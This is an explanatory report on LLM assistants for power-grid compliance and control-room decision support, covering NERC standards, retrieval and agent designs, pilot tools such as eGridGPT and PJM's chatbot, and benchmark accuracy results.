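# Generative AI assistants for compliance and operating decisions in power grids, and how they can fail

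## What do these assistants do, and what rules govern a power grid?

A generative AI assistant for a power grid is software, built on a large language model (LLM), that answers questions, drafts documents or recommends actions for utility staff in ordinary language. Grid companies are trying these assistants for compliance support and decision support. In compliance support, the assistant helps staff find, interpret and document what the rules require of the company. In decision support, it recommends how to operate the grid, such as which generator to turn down when a line carries too much power, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation.

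In North America, most of these rules come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system (the high-voltage lines, large power plants and control systems that supply wholesale electricity). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and oversees their enforcement.

### Balance, and the people who keep it

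Wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. The grid's frequency (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Automatic controls on generators correct small differences, and people in control rooms handle the rest. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory report on an LLM assistant for control rooms, divides the work into three steps: forecasting load, scheduling generation to meet it, and identifying which lines and equipment will carry the power.

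The person at the desk is a system operator, who has passed a NERC exam and trained on that network. The other titles in the rules belong to organisations, and one company often holds several. A balancing authority balances generation in its area with demand and exchanges with its neighbours. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage network in its area and keeps flows and voltages within limits. The reliability coordinator oversees both across a wider region and can direct them when a problem in one area threatens a neighbouring one.

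This chain of command has legal force. Under NERC's *TOP-001-6*, the standard for transmission operations, a power plant's operator must comply with an instruction from its transmission operator unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A plant operator who cannot comply must tell the transmission operator and, if relying on one of those requirements, must be able to produce a copy of it later.

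The system operator monitors the grid through two computer systems. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements from substations and power plants and sends switching commands back to them. The energy management system uses those measurements to estimate voltages and flows across the network, including at points with no meter. It also runs power flows, which calculate the voltages and line flows that result from a given set of generation, load and switch positions. By repeating the power flow with a different piece of equipment removed each time, it shows what each possible failure would do, but not how to respond. For that, Choi and colleagues write, operators depend on experience, memory and whatever tools they have, and an LLM assistant for the control room would fill this gap.

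### Operating limits and the N-1 rule

An operating limit is a bound on flow, voltage or stability that operators must keep the grid within. Some limits protect equipment, such as lines, which heat up and sag when they carry too much current. Others protect the whole system. The *Future Effective Consolidated Authoritative Document Glossary* (2026) from AESO, Alberta's grid operator, defines a stability limit as the maximum power flow possible through a particular point while the system stays stable. That maximum can be well below what the wires could physically carry.

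NERC's general term for an operating limit is System Operating Limit. Those that are more dangerous to exceed are called Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits. According to ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, which reproduces NERC's wording, exceeding one could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid into pieces, or cascading outages, in which each failure overloads the next piece of equipment. Each of these limits has a maximum time for which the grid may exceed it, never more than 30 minutes.

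The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator. N stands for all the equipment in service, and the 1 is the piece that fails. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) defines a contingency as the unexpected failure or outage of a system component. An operator may have to reduce the flow on a line that is well below its rating, because the loss of a neighbouring line would push the flow above that rating. A grid can violate the N-1 rule while every meter reads normal, so operators can detect the violation only by calculating what would happen after each possible loss.

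### How a standard is built

TOP-001-6 is 25 pages long and typical of its kind. It opens with its purpose, which is to prevent instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading outages. Under the heading "Applicability", it then lists the four types of organisation it binds: balancing authorities, transmission operators, generator operators and distribution providers. Most of the numbered requirements bind only some of the four, so an answer that is correct for one company can be wrong for another.

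Under Requirement R13, each transmission operator must "ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes". NERC's glossary defines the capitalized term as an evaluation, from live data, of present conditions and of the conditions that would follow a contingency, so a glance at the screens does not qualify. Because the operator must "ensure" that the assessment is performed, it need not run the assessment in-house. Alberta's version of the definition, dated to apply from 2028, explicitly allows the assessment to come from third-party services.

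Each requirement has a matching measure, which describes acceptable evidence. For R13, measure M13 suggests dated computer logs showing when each assessment ran, dated checklists, or other evidence. A separate passage sets how long the company must keep it, and the periods vary a good deal within the one document:

- for R13, a rolling 30 days;
- for operator logs and voice recordings under many of the other requirements, at least 90 days;
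- for any occasion on which the grid stayed beyond an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit for longer than the permitted time, three calendar years.

If the retention period is shorter than the time since the last audit, the enforcement body may ask for other proof that the company complied throughout that time.

A breach then gets two ratings. The violation risk factor reflects how much a breach could endanger the grid, and for R13 it is "High". The violation severity level reflects how far the company fell short. For R13, the auditor checks a sample 24-hour period, in which one missed half-hour is "Lower", two "Moderate", three "High", and four or more "Severe". A transmission operator can therefore commit a severe violation of a high-risk requirement on a day when nothing goes wrong on the grid. Some other breaches are always "Severe", such as failing to start the operating plan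 that brings an exceeded limit back under control (R14) or failing to work to the stricter limit when two limits for the same equipment differ (R18).

TOP-001-6 does not state its effective date and refers readers to a separate implementation plan. Dates also differ by jurisdiction. TOP-003-7, a companion standard on the data that grid operators may demand from other companies, took effect in the United States on 1 October 2026, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*, a presentation from NERC's regional body in Texas. In Ontario it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) from IESO, the province's grid operator. Ontario currently uses an older version, TOP-003-6.1, which IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for NERC Reliability Standards and NPCC Criteria* lists as enforceable from October 2025. Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de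 l'énergie, gives a date of 1 October 2027 for TOP-003-7 in *Reliability standards effective future date*.

Newer versions of TOP-003 are already circulating. Coyne gives 1 April 2029 as the US date for TOP-003-8 and lists a draft TOP-003-9 that went to ballot this summer. Someone who searches for "TOP-003" today can therefore find four texts, only one of which binds a US company. Parts of a single standard can also take effect at different times. EOP-011-4, on emergency operations, took effect in October 2024, but some of its parts do not bind until April 2027. When NERC withdraws a requirement, it leaves the number unused. R19 and R22 of TOP-001-6 now read "Reserved", so an old company procedure that cites R19 refers to a requirement that is no longer in the text.

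Some wording in the rules is unsettled even after approval. In an order effective 26 May 2026, FERC addressed changes to the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, NERC's mandatory security rules, which also affect how a company may run an AI tool. Several revised provisions contain an exception, "per system capability", that companies can invoke for themselves. FERC directed NERC to develop criteria for using this exception.

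### Audits, self-reports and penalties

NERC's power in the United States comes from Section 215 of the Federal Power Act. When NERC proposes a standard, it sends FERC more than the requirements. For a package that included TOP-003-8, NERC also asked for approval of the implementation plans, risk factors and severity levels, and for the retirement of the versions being replaced, according to an order in the Federal Register (2026).

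Six Regional Entities do most of the monitoring. According to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the US Department of Energy in April 2024, over 1,800 registered companies keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards, and NERC and the Regional Entities review all of that evidence or a sample of it. The auditors' method is largely public. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six, announced a new version of the audit checklist and new audit worksheets, including one for TOP-003-7, in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026). A company can read the worksheet before an audit and prepare its file to match, which is one reason drafting evidence seems well suited to an LLM.

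Companies also report their own violations. A utility that discovers a gap in its R13 logs can submit a self-report, correct the cause and settle the matter with its Regional Entity. But if the company's own checks miss the gap, the violation goes unreported until an audit or an incident exposes it, and with a 30-day retention period the logs may have been deleted by then.

NERC's *Violation Risk Factor and Violation Severity Level Assignments* (2014) explains, for an earlier version of TOP-001, that the risk factor and severity level together help determine the starting range for a penalty. The severity level does not depend on whether the company has broken the rule before or whether anything excuses or aggravates the breach. FERC (2008) described adjusting for those factors as a separate step. Penalties can be modest. RTO Insider's *TOP-001-6*, a page of trade news filed under the standard's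 name, mentions settlements in which three utilities paid a total of $185,000.

### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM is a model trained on large amounts of text that produces its answer by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), describes generative AI as producing "statistically probable outputs" from learned patterns.

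Suppose the text so far is "a transmission operator must ensure a Real-time Assessment at least once every". A model whose training data contained R13 many times will probably continue with "30 minutes". For a more obscure rule, the same procedure may produce an interval that is merely typical of such rules, in a sentence that reads equally well.

Retrieval means looking up passages in a set of documents and giving them to the LLM to base its answer on. Commonly, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives their text to the LLM with the question. The LLM can then draw on documents that were never in its training data, such as the utility's own procedures or a standard that took effect last week, and the reader can check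 the answer against the passages. However, the LLM still writes by predicting text, and its answer can be no better than the passages the search returned. If the search returns TOP-003-6.1, the assistant may fluently describe rules that applied to a US company last month but no longer do.

An agent is an assistant that can also call other software, such as a grid simulator or a database, and act on the results over several steps. The LLM writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a power flow with a certain line out of service. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the LLM uses to predict the next step. The simulator does the arithmetic, which an LLM alone does poorly, but the LLM's output still determines which case the simulator runs and how the final answer describes the result.

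### From the filing cabinet to the switch

The uses of these tools can be roughly ordered by how much human work and checking comes between the assistant's answer and the physical equipment.

| Use | Example | What lies between the answer and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Finding the requirement that sets the interval for Real-time Assessments | A reader who can open the passage, and everyone who later acts on it |
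| Drafting evidence | Summarising 30 days of assessment logs for an audit | Compliance staff and the auditor; the operations are already in the past |
| Interpreting a duty | Judging whether a contractor's assessment satisfies R13 | The author of the company's procedure and the operators who follow it |
| Advising a planner | Suggesting which line can be out for maintenance next week | The planner's own studies and the control room's checks on the day |
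| Advising a system operator | Suggesting which generator to turn down to relieve an overload | One control-room team, perhaps with minutes to decide |
| Acting through software | Sending the new setting to the generator | Automatic checks and protective equipment |

An assistant provides compliance support when it searches, drafts or interprets, and decision support when it advises a planner or system operator. Software that acts by itself is not decision support, because nobody accepts or rejects what it proposes. Compliance support and decision support overlap because good operation is a legal duty. For example, advice that keeps the grid beyond an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit for longer than the permitted time is bad engineering and also leads to a violation of R12.

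An assistant's closeness to the equipment is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. A system operator may reject a poor suggestion immediately, whereas a misinterpreted duty can enter a written procedure that every shift then follows for months. Still, the order broadly agrees with Stewart and colleagues, who sort uses by consequence. They want fallbacks and manual modes for high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection (the automatic disconnection of faulty equipment), and they accept more automation for uses such as customers' energy reports.

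A tool's label can also suggest that it is closer to operating equipment than the evidence supports. Choi and colleagues designed eGridGPT to advise system operators by analysing procedures, suggesting actions and simulating them. A human would make the final decision, because the software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The preliminary case study in their report tested it on matching equipment names in the control room's model of the grid with those in the planners' model, a task much further from operating the equipment. That work is useful, but success at it gives little reason to trust the system's advice during an emergency.

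The industry's experience with other kinds of AI does not settle the matter either. Ordinary machine learning finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, often with methods such as decision trees that produce no prose. In load forecasting, a familiar example, a model uses weather, calendar and past consumption data to predict demand in megawatts. Utilities have used neural networks for this since the 1990s, and they can check each forecast against meter readings within a day or so. They have no such readings for checking whether an assistant explained R13 correctly. NERC discusses demand forecasting and predictive maintenance under grid operations, and the use of AI to maintain compliance or self-report violations under a separate heading.

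## Why do grid companies want them, and where are they in use?

### Hours of paperwork

FERC must estimate how much time companies spend on record-keeping under its rules, and this year it has published three different totals for the CIP security standards. A February notice estimated 833,369 hours a year, worth about $64.4 million. In June, FERC (2026) raised this to 1,073,723 hours and $83.0 million in a statement for the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews such paperwork. Most of the increase, 230,800 hours, is what FERC labels one-time work to adapt to newly approved versions of the standards. However, a notice FERC (2026) issued on 9 June gives only 683,088 hours. Its table omits the separate line for CIP-003-10, which is the largest item at 384,635 hours, and 6,000 hours of voluntary filings. These omissions account for the whole difference, so the higher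 June figure is the one to use.

The estimate covers documenting compliance with the CIP standards and keeping the records. It excludes the security work itself and operating standards such as TOP-001-6. CIP-003-10, on security management, makes up so much of it because the standard applies to small companies as well as large ones. FERC expects 1,579 companies to spend about 244 hours each on it every year, or about six working weeks. Companies keep the records themselves or send them to NERC and its Regional Entities. FERC's staff expect nearly all of the records to be electronic, which makes them easy to give to an assistant.

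These totals can change a lot because of bookkeeping. The previously approved figure was 2,639,597 hours. FERC attributes the 60% fall partly to removing double-counted work and an old one-time item, so it does not mean compliance became that much easier.

The labour cost per company is also small. For the 1,492 US companies that FERC counts in NERC's registry, $83 million averages about $56,000 each, or roughly a third of a full-time employee at FERC's main rate of $77.30 an hour. An assistant that removed a tenth of the work would save the average company less than $6,000 a year, before paying for the software and for checking its output. Large utilities have more to gain, but labour costs alone hardly explain the interest.

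A better explanation for grid companies' interest is the length of the rulebook and how often it changes. NERC's standards ran to 1,926 pages in 2023, and Choi and colleagues put the total at several thousand when they include regional standards, grid operators' manuals and a utility's own procedures. Much of that text keeps changing. In September 2025 FERC (2025) proposed to approve new versions of eleven CIP security standards, along with four new definitions and 18 modified ones. In March 2026 FERC approved CIP-003-10 and, at the same time, CIP-003-11, which will replace it. The same month FERC (2026) approved CIP-002-8 with a new definition of "control center". The definition matters because the CIP standards treat large control centers as high-impact and smaller ones as medium-impact, and most of the requirements apply only to those two groups. Outside the security rules, a revised cold-weather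 standard, EOP-012, took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FERC.

For each change, someone has to compare the old and new versions, find the company procedures that cite the old one, rewrite them, and make sure the evidence an auditor will want still exists. This is mostly reading and redrafting, which LLMs do quickly. People do it imperfectly. For example, FERC's February notice still describes CIP-012-1 as a standard that "will be subject to enforcement by July 1, 2022".

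### Alarms, ramps and overdue studies

Control rooms are short of operators' attention. SCADA raises an alarm whenever a measurement crosses a set threshold, and one fault can set off many alarms at once, so the operator has to work out from the list what happened. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the load during the Texas winter storm of February 2021 at more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. The storm figure is an estimate based on the size of the network run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, not a count from its logs. According to the paper, utilities have asked the vendors of energy management systems to solve the problem for more than a decade, without much progress.

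Supply and demand have also become harder to predict. Where wind and solar supply a large share of power, operators have to forecast generation as well as demand, and when the sun sets, batteries and gas plants must take over from solar within a few hours. Extreme weather narrows the margin between supply and demand. Kroposki's slide presentation *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, from the national laboratory behind eGridGPT, puts demand in the same Texas storm at 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts expected in an extreme winter. North American grid operators declared the most serious level of energy emergency, an actual shortage of energy, six times in 2017 and 25 times in 2023, according to the eGridGPT report.

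Existing software is poorly suited to handling several problems at once. In 2022, a derecho (a long, fast-moving line of windstorms) crossed the territory of the utility American Electric Power, part of the grid that PJM runs in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM faced 16 transmission outages, ten contingencies to guard against and several limits under pressure. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that PJM's tools and procedures are built for one contingency and one limit at a time. PJM ordered the utility to cut off some customers in advance because the risk of cascading outages was too high.

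Engineering studies pile up partly because planners and control rooms often use different names and numbers for the same equipment. Matching the two models usually takes the staff of a regional organisation several weeks. Until they finish, planners cannot easily start a study from the grid's real condition, for instance to prepare for a hurricane. Engineers also have to check planned outages. Kroposki lists automating those studies as a use for eGridGPT, at 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. His slide does not separate what the software has achieved from what the laboratory is aiming for.

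Grid companies can also depend on what experienced staff remember. Choi and colleagues draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of decisions under pressure, in which experienced people such as firefighters recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and act on that. A control room that works this way loses part of its capacity when a veteran retires, and written procedures replace only some of what is lost. ERCOT lists workforce constraints among the industry's pressures. At PJM, staff who need a rule quickly have typically asked a colleague who knows the documents, but that colleague may be busy or may have left.

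Some control-room tasks don't need an LLM. State estimation, the calculation that fills in missing measurements, typically runs within 60 seconds and solves about 99.9% of cases with ordinary mathematics. An LLM could instead help operators decide what to do with the output of such programs.

### The tools and how far they have got

| Tool | What it reads | What it returns | Who decides | Stage |
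|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT (US national renewable energy laboratory) | The operator's question, live grid data, procedures | Suggested actions, tested by simulation | System operator | Research concept with one preliminary test |
| SEA-IT, the same laboratory's alarm tool | Alarms, operating instructions, maps | A likely explanation and proposed next steps | System operator | Research tool |
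| PJM's document chatbot | Public manuals, the tariff, the operating agreement | Answers in conversation | The employee who asked | Trial over several months |
| California ISO's outage assistant | Reports of equipment outages | Search results and summaries | Grid operator's staff | Pilot announced in July 2025 |
| Diablo Canyon's document assistant | Plant records and regulatory documents | Search results and summaries | Plant staff | In use for document search |

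eGridGPT has the most fully described design. The operator's question reaches the LLM together with live measurements and the latest contingency results. The LLM drafts suggestions, which the operator does not yet see. A digital twin, meaning a simulation of the actual grid that runs on its current data, then tests them, and the software forwards only the workable ones. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and have the software repeat the simulations. A final filter removes any suggestion that could cause a major disruption, for example by disconnecting a critical line, and the operator chooses from what is left.

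In the equipment-matching test, the LLM that Choi and colleagues used produced a mapping within a minute, while people need several weeks. This comparison overstates the time saved, because it sets the LLM's running time against a complete human process and leaves out preparation and checking. To test accuracy, they fed the mapped data into a planning model, simulated one event on the grid, and compared the power flow on one major path and the frequency at one point with results from the control room's own model. The curves were very similar, which is encouraging, but a wrong match on equipment far from that path could have gone unnoticed.

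SEA-IT, short for SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool, is an agent meant to help operators deal with the flood of alarms. In the example on Kroposki's slides, an operator suspects a "DCS event", which in NERC's usage is a sudden loss of supply, and asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. It finds that measurements from many substations have stopped and proposes restarting the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and proposes a new power flow, and after that reports a falling frequency and proposes adjusting the generators under automatic control. Each proposal ends with the same "Y/N" prompt, although restarting a data link and changing the output of power plants are very different decisions. The tool also forecasts rising demand, warns that an energy emergency may be coming and brings up the procedure from the relevant NERC standard. The slides give no results from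 a working control room. Other organizations are also building control-room tools, including EPRI, the utilities' research institute, which has an alarm assistant, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is working with Amazon.

The grid operators' own accounts are more modest. PJM uploaded its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement to Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building chatbots, and gave the resulting chatbot to pilot users. After several months, Walter and colleagues judged it "not perfect" but potentially a significant help to productivity, with fewer questions going to the in-house experts. They don't report an error rate or the amount of time saved. PJM describes the chatbot as a small project with minimal risk, which is fair for a tool that searches public documents, as long as nobody copies an unchecked answer into a procedure.

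Judging by what it has published, ERCOT has gone less far with LLMs. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes them as promising "supportive tools" if experts oversee them. The obstacles it lists include a shortage of training data about power systems, missing safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles. The two machine-learning tools it names as current at ERCOT have other purposes. One forecasts the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other looks for unusual market prices.

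California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, is piloting Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI, to go through outage reports that engineers otherwise read themselves. This task falls between document search and operating advice. Staff use the reports to judge which equipment will be available, so a summary that leaves out an outage could be more serious than a clumsy answer about a tariff.

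Nuclear plants have even more use for document search, since decades of procedures, maintenance records and licensing papers govern almost everything they do. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, would install an assistant from the start-up Atomic Canyon. It helps staff find and summarise documents and has no part in running the reactors. Of the five tools in the table, it is the closest to routine work and one of the least involved with equipment.

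### What the surveys count

Industry surveys suggest much wider adoption than this list does. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 companies, 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% were still exploring it. A company can call AI a strategic focus while still exploring it, and "AI" can mean an ordinary demand forecast as well as a chatbot. ERCOT describes adoption across the industry as ranging from minimal to full integration, which is vaguer but probably more accurate. Neither percentage measures how many system operators consult an LLM during a shift.

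The evidence of benefit is similarly thin. The tool's own developers measured the mapping result. PJM's verdict is an informed opinion after a trial. Announcements by vendors and their customers mostly describe expected savings. A convincing test would time staff on the same questions with and without the assistant, including time spent checking, and count the errors in both groups. Neither PJM's paper nor the eGridGPT report contains such a test.

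### The case for adoption

It would be unfair, though, to hold the assistant to a standard that the present process does not meet. PJM reviews outage tickets by hand to work out whether new transmission equipment is about to go live, and Walter and colleagues call that review "error-prone and time consuming". Even FERC, whose job requires accuracy about these rules, published a burden total that left out its largest line. An operator who faces an alarm every second will miss some with or without software. If an assistant makes fewer mistakes than a tired person with four minutes and several thousand pages to check, refusing to use it leads to more mistakes, even though nobody will record them as incidents caused by AI.

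Assistants are also easier to start with than earlier kinds of machine learning. PJM set up a team of volunteers in 2019 to build its own models, and some projects took years. One model forecast certain power exchanges with neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM had to abandon it because no dedicated staff were available to maintain it. The chatbot needed existing documents and a product that Microsoft maintains. Someone must still replace the documents whenever a manual changes, but that is less work than retraining a forecasting model.

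The outage tickets are perhaps the strongest reason to use LLMs in particular. PJM tested machine learning on them, and one method gave a reasonable balance between false alarms and missed cases. PJM dropped it because each company writes its tickets differently, so the text had to be prepared separately for each one. LLMs handle inconsistent free text well, and a newer tool might avoid much of that preparation. PJM decided to leave this critical task to human judgment and has not reported trying such a tool.

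A sceptic can point to strengths in the manual process that are easy to overlook. A colleague who knows the tariff can say "I'm not sure, ask the lawyers", and will remember the exception that applied last year. PJM's engineers saw a need for human checks even on software that contains no LLM. After the 2022 storm, they developed a method for calculating how much demand to cut when several limits are under pressure. It passed its tests, but in internal discussion they still concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility. The need to verify an assistant's output therefore reduces the time it saves. Checking an answer about a manual may only mean opening one passage, but checking an order to cut off customers during a storm could take most of the time the operator has.

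## How accurate are they on power-sector questions and grid rules?

An assistant's answers need more checking the more often they are wrong. PJM's account of its chatbot includes no error rate, so the evidence has to come from tests in which researchers ask an LLM a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with reference answers. Most of these tests examine an LLM on its own, without access to a utility's documents.

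### EPRI's benchmark

EPRI released the broadest of these tests in December 2025. It has more than 2,100 questions on 35 topics, which 94 experts wrote and reviewed using public sources, according to the American Public Power Association. The test has three increasingly realistic stages. The LLM first answers multiple-choice questions from what it learned in training, then answers the same questions with permission to search the web. Finally, it writes short answers to a subset of the questions without seeing the answer options.

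The slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give multiple-choice scores for nine models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest score, 86%. The lowest was 76%, from one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own computers. The slides also report results for four models on all three steps. EPRI ran each of these models three times and reported the median, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

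| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 88% | 88% | 52% |

These scores give more weight to harder questions. A question for a leading expert counts three times as much as one for an early-career engineer, and a question for an experienced engineer counts twice as much.

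Web search raised scores by at most four points. Removing the answer options lowered them by 21 to 36 points and changed the ranking. A utility that chose its LLM by multiple-choice score would have picked Grok 4, which earned just over half the available points on open questions. Some of the drop may come from question selection, since EPRI rewrote only a subset as open questions, but selection alone is very unlikely to explain a drop this large.

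Three of the models appear on both slides, and each one's multiple-choice score was one or two points higher when EPRI gave harder questions more weight. If both slides used the same questions, these models did slightly better on the hard ones. Either engineers and LLMs find different questions difficult, or the options on the hard questions made the correct answer easier to guess.

On expert-level questions without answer options, the leading models scored 46 to 71%, according to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025). Behr's *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (2025) reported 63% for GPT-5 on the hardest open questions and 46 to 59% for four other models. Both give 46% as the lowest score, but neither explains why the highest scores differ. In both, even the best model got more than a quarter of these questions wrong.

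EPRI's summaries give no score for human engineers on the same questions under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether 67% is worse than what utility staff get today by asking a busy colleague. An engineer would probably do very well in one or two of the 35 topics and poorly in most of the others, and would usually know which topics they were weak in.

These results are also becoming outdated. EPRI now adds models to an interactive chart on *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as it tests them, so a utility can find current scores there. The findings beside the chart describe the same pattern as in December, with open questions harder than multiple choice and web search helping only slightly.

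### Retrieval over grid codes

A company's own assistant would normally search a chosen set of documents rather than the open web. *GridCodex* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on grid codes, the rules for how a country's or region's grid operates and what equipment may connect to it. The 148 test questions and reference answers belong to Huawei, the researchers' employer, and cover documents from regulators in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, the European Union and Bangladesh.

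Plain retrieval searches the documents with the question as the user typed it, whereas GridCodex rewrites the question before searching. GridCodex looks up the technical terms in a glossary, adds their definitions, and translates the result into English, the language of most grid codes. It also divides the documents into their smallest headed sections, so that clauses stay whole, and uses a method called RAPTOR, in which an LLM summarises groups of related passages and then summarises the summaries. A search can then find either a single clause or an overview of several.

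Shi and colleagues scored answer quality from 0 to 1, combining accuracy, completeness and usefulness. They also measured how often the top 30 passages contained the information needed to answer the question.

| Documents | Quality, no retrieval | Quality, plain retrieval | Quality, GridCodex | Needed information found: plain retrieval | Needed information found: GridCodex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
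| Hong Kong | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.946 | 18% | 100% |
| Netherlands | 0.602 | 0.519 | 0.852 | 10% | 92% |
| European Union | 0.602 | 0.645 | 0.843 | 10% | 91% |
| Bangladesh | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.877 | 0% | 90% |

GridCodex scores about 0.20 higher than plain retrieval and 0.18 higher than no retrieval, averaged over the four sets. The paper's headline improvement of 26.4% looks larger because it is a relative gain.

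For Hong Kong and the Netherlands, plain retrieval did worse than no retrieval. The LLM received passages that mostly lacked the answer and based its reply on them anyway. Plain retrieval still scored 0.978 in both places on faithfulness, which measures whether an answer agrees with the retrieved passages. An answer can therefore agree almost perfectly with its sources and still be wrong when the system retrieves the wrong ones.

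The comparison probably overstates GridCodex's advantage. Plain retrieval also used RAPTOR, so most of the gain presumably comes from rewriting and translating the question. Shi and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results largely to mismatched languages and ambiguous terms. A US compliance engineer asks in English about rules written in English, so plain retrieval should find more and leave less room for improvement. The glossary could still help with terms that NERC defines, such as "Real-time Assessment".

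The scoring is also a problem because the same LLM, Qwen3-235B, wrote the answers and graded them, using experts' reference answers as a guide. A model may grade too leniently the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. The Bangladesh result is especially suspect, since plain retrieval scored 0.805 there without ever finding the information it needed. The rules may already have been in the LLM's training data, or the grading may have been too generous. The paper also mentions validation by experts from Southern Grid and other outside bodies but doesn't describe what they checked.

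On the Dutch questions, answer quality rose from 0.740 with a 30-billion-parameter model to 0.852 with the 235-billion-parameter one (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training). But faithfulness fell from 0.995 to 0.968, because the larger model occasionally added connections that the documents do not contain. In a compliance answer, an invented link between two clauses could lead the answer to state a duty that doesn't exist or omit a real one.

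This kind of search can't answer some questions, because no single passage holds the answer. *Seed-Anchored Budget-Bounded Graph Rendering for Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of a small LLM on questions about digital models of power networks with up to 72,000 objects. On the large networks, the study's own method got only 40 to 50% of counting questions right, and no retrieval method could answer a question about the largest value in the whole network. "How many of our procedures still cite R19?" is the same sort of question, because the answer depends on every procedure, not just the few passages that match best. An ordinary text search would be more dependable for that question.

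### Two professional examinations

In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested models on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission exam covering reactor theory, plant components and thermodynamics. The 14 exam papers, from 2015 to 2021, contain 697 usable four-option questions. Human candidates needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up.

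The test covers only one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. Hwang and colleagues chose an open-weight model that fits on a single workstation because nuclear companies are often not allowed to send plant documents to outside servers. The results don't show how well the largest commercial models would do.

Gemma, as Google released it, answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exam papers. Retrieval from US Department of Energy training handbooks raised its score to between 62% and 65%. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower subject) helped more than retrieval did, raising the score to 75.61% without retrieval. The fine-tuning used 3,577 other questions from the regulator's question bank, with explanations written by another LLM. The best combination of fine-tuning and retrieval scored 79.77% and passed eight of the 14 papers. Hwang and colleagues remark that a person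 with that pass record would not be considered reliably qualified.

The original model's low score of 52% is a little strange, because it got 71% of the questions with a diagram right but only 47% of those with text alone, while the fine-tuned versions did better on text alone. The two groups contain different questions, so the diagrams may not be the cause. Still, the low score could partly reflect how the model handled the format, in which case the gain from fine-tuning would overstate the gain in knowledge.

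Training on a question bank also left a gap in the model's knowledge. On the 2015 paper for boiling water reactors, the best version scored 11 points below its own average for that reactor type, while the original model scored less than four points below its average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the training questions covered some of that paper's subjects poorly, and they warn that an assistant in use would not sound less confident on such subjects.

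Even a passing score would be little evidence that a model knows the rules, because the examination leaves out site-specific regulations, emergency procedures and the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits and conditions in its licence. A compliance assistant at a nuclear plant would mostly have to handle those documents. Accuracy also varied with question type in *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a separate benchmark on nuclear science, where LLMs did better on yes/no questions than on ones that required a calculation.

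*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests models on language closer to that of formal standards. It gave 45 models multiple-choice questions from security certifications, including a set on IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. IEC 62443 is separate from NERC's CIP standards but has a similar style, with defined terms, prescribed steps and distinctions that matter only inside the standard.

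The leading models scored 95% or more on a test of general security knowledge and mostly over 80% on questions from Cisco's networking certificates. On questions about IEC 62443, GPT-5 scored 69.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.6%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.1% and was the only one to exceed 80%, which Keppler and colleagues treat as a typical pass mark. On questions about configuring one vendor's security products, the best score was 62.4%.

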